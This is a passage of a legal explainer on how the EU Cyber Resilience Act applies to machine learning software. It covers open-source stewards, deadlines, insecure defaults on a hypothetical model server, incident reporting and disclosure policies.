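The CVE rules bind only CNAs, and most of their provisions on settings are advice. Governments can impose duties on the suppliers themselves. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes security a condition of selling software and connected devices in the EU, whether or not a flaw has a CVE ID. It also requires suppliers to plan for reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. A supplier that blames a customer's configuration may therefore have to explain why it did not foresee that configuration.

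The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance, which is more than 80 pages long, is not binding, but the national authorities that enforce the Act will probably consult it.

### Which machine learning products the Act covers

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that businesses supply in the EU and that will foreseeably connect to a device or network. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that a product that only transmits signals, without digitally encoded information, does not meet the connection test. This exception is unlikely to cover machine learning software.

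The Act can cover free products. According to the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its articles, whether open-source software is covered depends mainly on whether the supplier makes money from it.

| Who supplies the software | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A company that sells it, or gives it away as a platform for selling other services | Manufacturer, with all the duties |
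| An organisation that gives lasting support to free software meant for commercial use, but is not its manufacturer | Open-source software steward, with lighter duties |
| Developers who do not make money from it, with no steward behind them | Outside the Act |
| A person who contributes code to somebody else's project | Outside the Act |

Article 24 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires an open-source software steward to have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities. A steward must also report attacks to the extent that it takes part in development. Article 64(10) exempts stewards from fines. The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts both PyTorch and Ray, looks like a steward. A company such as Anyscale, which helps to develop a free product and sells a hosted version of it, is harder to classify. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final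 Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* lists steward status among the industry concerns that the guidance left unresolved.

Under Article 13(8) of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a company that builds a paid product on free software must handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including components written by volunteers. If it finds a flaw in a component, Article 13(6) requires it to tell the component's maintainers and share any fix it develops. If the Llama Stack dispute had concerned a paid product, the seller would have had to deal with the unsafe pyzmq function regardless of which project was at fault.

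The Act covers hosted services only in part. It includes a supplier's remote processing if the supplier is responsible for that software and the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. Claude Desktop probably meets this test, because the app cannot answer questions without Anthropic's servers. A service that customers use only through a website would usually fall under NIS2, a separate EU law on network security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that some cloud services may have to comply with both laws.

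It is unclear whether the Act covers model weights that a company publishes by themselves. Article 3(4) defines software as "computer code", and weights are numbers, although some model files also contain code. If an application includes a model, the Act covers the whole application. Under recital 51, suppliers of AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk should consider "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks". NVIDIA argues that adversarial attacks are rarely vulnerabilities in a model, but suppliers of high-risk systems have to assess them whether the weakness is in the model or elsewhere.

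### When the duties begin

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the organisations that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of attacks and severe incidents under Article 14 |
| 11 December 2027 | Everything else, including secure defaults, risk assessments and disclosure policies |

EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, marks the Act as changed since its adoption, but in July 2026 Jones Day gave the same dates for the reporting duties and most of the other duties.

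The reporting date is less certain for stewards. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes their duty alongside that of manufacturers. However, stewards' duty to report comes only from Article 24, and Article 71 brings forward Article 14 but not Article 24. On that reading, stewards don't have to report until December 2027.

The Act's reporting duty applies to old and new products alike, but under Article 69, a product that was on the EU market before 11 December 2027 has to meet the other requirements only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date. Orrick explains that a later version of a program counts as newly placed on the market only if it is a substantial modification. A supplier could therefore sell a server with an insecure default in 2026, issue minor updates for years, and never have to change the default.

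That exemption will be hard to keep for a product that the supplier is still developing. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that even a security update may count as a substantial modification if it creates risks the supplier had not foreseen, for example by adding an interface that outsiders can reach. An update that only reduces risk does not count, so a supplier can add a login to an old product without losing the exemption.

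### A private-network server on the open internet

Suppose the company behind Fernbox starts selling its model server in the EU in 2028. The server has no login, and the manual restricts it to private networks. Within months, researchers find thousands of copies on the open internet, as happened with Ray.

Fernbox's best argument starts with its intended purpose. Article 3(23) defines this as the use the manufacturer intends, including the "specific context and conditions of use" in its instructions and sales material, and a private network is such a condition. The security requirements in Annex I also apply only "where applicable", based on the supplier's own risk assessment. Recital 55 suggests that a supplier can deal with some risks by "limiting the intended purpose of the product to trusted environments".

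Recital 55 concerns requirements that do not apply to a product, for example because they are incompatible with its nature, but a model server can require a login. Annex I requires protection from unauthorised access through mechanisms such as authentication, and a "secure by default configuration". The only exception to secure defaults is for a tailor-made product whose business customer has agreed to different terms. This does not cover a server that anyone can download, and a warning in the manual does not count as the customer's agreement. The CVE rules let a CNA excuse a dangerous default that is widely known and well documented, but the Act has no equivalent provision.

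Fernbox's risk assessment must also cover use beyond private networks. Article 13(3) requires it to analyse the product's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable use". Article 3(24) defines the latter as use "likely to result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", even if the supplier did not intend it. Article 6 likewise requires a product to be secure when customers use it as intended or under conditions the supplier can reasonably foresee.

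However, the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use that conflicts with the intended purpose but "may result" from foreseeable behaviour. Annex II requires a supplier to tell users about significant risks from such misuse. The warning in the manual may be enough if putting Fernbox on the internet is only misuse, but the supplier has to take it into account in the design if it is foreseeable use.

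The two definitions overlap, since both can cover a customer who ignores the manual. "Likely" is a stricter test than "may", so evidence of what customers do should matter a great deal. Exposure would look likely if thousands of servers were exposed, but a single one would suggest misuse. By 2028, so many customers had already exposed similar products that Fernbox could hardly claim to be surprised.

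| Duty | Where it is | What it depends on | Result for Fernbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the intended purpose and security environment | Annex II, point 4 | The supplier's stated purpose | Met by the manual |
| Warn about significant risks | Annex II, point 5 | Stated purpose and foreseeable misuse | Met if the warning explains the danger |
| Assess the risks | Article 13(3) | Stated purpose and foreseeable use | Must consider exposed servers if exposure is likely |
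| Ship with secure defaults and access control | Annex I, Part I, points 2(b) and 2(d) | The risk assessment | Probably needs a login |
| Report attacks | Article 14 | Reliable evidence of an attack | Must probably report, whatever the manual contains |

The Commission's guidance seems to favour this reading. *The new CRA guidance in practice*, by the security firm Schutzwerk, considers whether a supplier can leave the remaining risk for its customers to accept, and explains that the supplier must measure that risk against an appropriate level of security for the product, taking into account foreseeable use and the affected users. But no authority has yet had to decide such a case, because the duty does not begin until December 2027.

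Article 13(7) requires a supplier to document relevant security information it receives from others and, where applicable, to update its risk assessment. If a researcher sends Fernbox a count of exposed servers, the company can reject the report as a configuration problem but must still record it. An authority that later asks for the risk assessment could check whether Fernbox considered the count.

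The Act is more lenient towards a supplier whose customer removes a protection. If Fernbox came with a login and an administrator switched it off despite a clear warning, the product would still have been secure by default. Compliance under Article 6 is also judged on the assumption that customers install and maintain a product properly. The supplier would have a problem only if so many customers switched off the login that it could foresee this, perhaps because the login made ordinary work impossible.

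Annex I also requires products to protect commands, programs and configuration from changes that the user has not authorised. This requirement is relevant to the earlier disputes that were not about default settings. In many of the MCP flaws, for example, outsiders changed a configuration entry to start a program. A supplier of an affected product would struggle to argue that the user had chosen the command.

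### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in their products. Each report goes to ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) through an online platform that ENISA runs.

| Deadline | What the manufacturer sends |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after it learns of the attack | An early warning, with the EU countries where it knows the product is available |
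| 72 hours after it learns of the attack | General information about the flaw and the attack, and what users can do |
| 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available | A final report on the flaw's severity and impact, any known attackers, and the fix |

Severe incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into a supplier's updates, have the same first two deadlines. The final report is due a month after the second notification.

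If criminals used exposed Fernbox servers to mine cryptocurrency, it would be harder for the company to argue under the Act than under the CVE rules that a missing login is a design choice and so not a vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and does not mention the violation of a security policy. Recital 68 gives weaknesses in a product's authentication as an example of what suppliers should report. The definition of active exploitation also requires that the attacker acted without the system owner's permission, and an owner who leaves a server open by mistake has not given that permission.

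The reporting duty requires reliable evidence of a malicious attack, so a researcher's harmless demonstration does not trigger it. But a researcher who finds such evidence can report it to a CSIRT, which must then inform the manufacturer without undue delay under Article 15(4). The manufacturer would then find it hard to claim it did not know. Under Article 17(4), reporting does not itself increase the manufacturer's liability, so the manufacturer has one less reason to hesitate.

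The deadline for the final report is harder to apply to a disputed flaw. If Fernbox refuses to add a login, there may never be a fix to start the 14-day period. But advice to use a firewall might count as a "mitigating measure", and the period could then start almost at once.

Customers may benefit more from Article 14(8), which requires the manufacturer to tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer does not do so in time, a CSIRT may inform them instead. Fernbox's customers could therefore get a warning even if the company never accepted that its product was at fault.

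These reports do not automatically become public. A CSIRT normally shares them with its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page describes an additional law, adopted in December 2025, on when a CSIRT may delay sharing a report. The Act lists an ongoing coordinated disclosure as one possible reason.

Markovic (2026) confirmed in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was running by 14 September. No figures appear to have been published yet on how many reports it has received or how suppliers have handled disputed flaws. ENISA's first report on trends and the Commission's review of the platform are due by September 2028.

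### Disclosure policies and CVE records

From December 2027, Annex I of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to "put in place and enforce" a coordinated disclosure policy and provide an address for reports. According to recital 76, the policy should give the manufacturer a chance to diagnose and repair a flaw before details become public. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities "without delay", but the Act sets no specific time limit for a fix, an embargo or a reply to a researcher. It leaves the legal protection of researchers largely to national governments, and recital 75 encourages those governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers.

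The Act also does not require a CVE ID. Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the flaw, the affected product, the impact, the severity and the remedy. This is most of what a good CVE record contains, but a scanner may not find it without a shared identifier. The publication duty depends on a fix, so it does not apply to a manufacturer that declines to make one. Such a manufacturer may be breaking its duty to repair flaws, but an authority would first have to establish that the product had one.

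ENISA can add a reported flaw to the European vulnerability database once a fix or other protective measure is available, but only if the manufacturer agrees (Article 17(5)). In the CVE Program, a supplier's objection does not by itself keep a flaw out of the catalogue. A researcher who wants a public entry for a disputed flaw is therefore more likely to get one through the CVE Program.

The guide to disclosure programmes that CISA and its partners published on 15 July 2026 covers some of what the Act leaves open, such as how quickly to acknowledge a report. TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* describes a recommended process that begins when a report arrives and continues through legal authorisation and remediation. The guide is voluntary, but the NSA (2026) called a programme that follows its best practices "essential for any supplier committed to safeguarding"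 its customers.

The guide's advice not to assume that customers have followed the hardening instructions is similar to the Act's test of foreseeable use. Fernbox could use the guide to write its disclosure policy and decide how urgently to act on the open upload page. Neither document gives the researcher a way to appeal if Fernbox still decides that the page is not a vulnerability.
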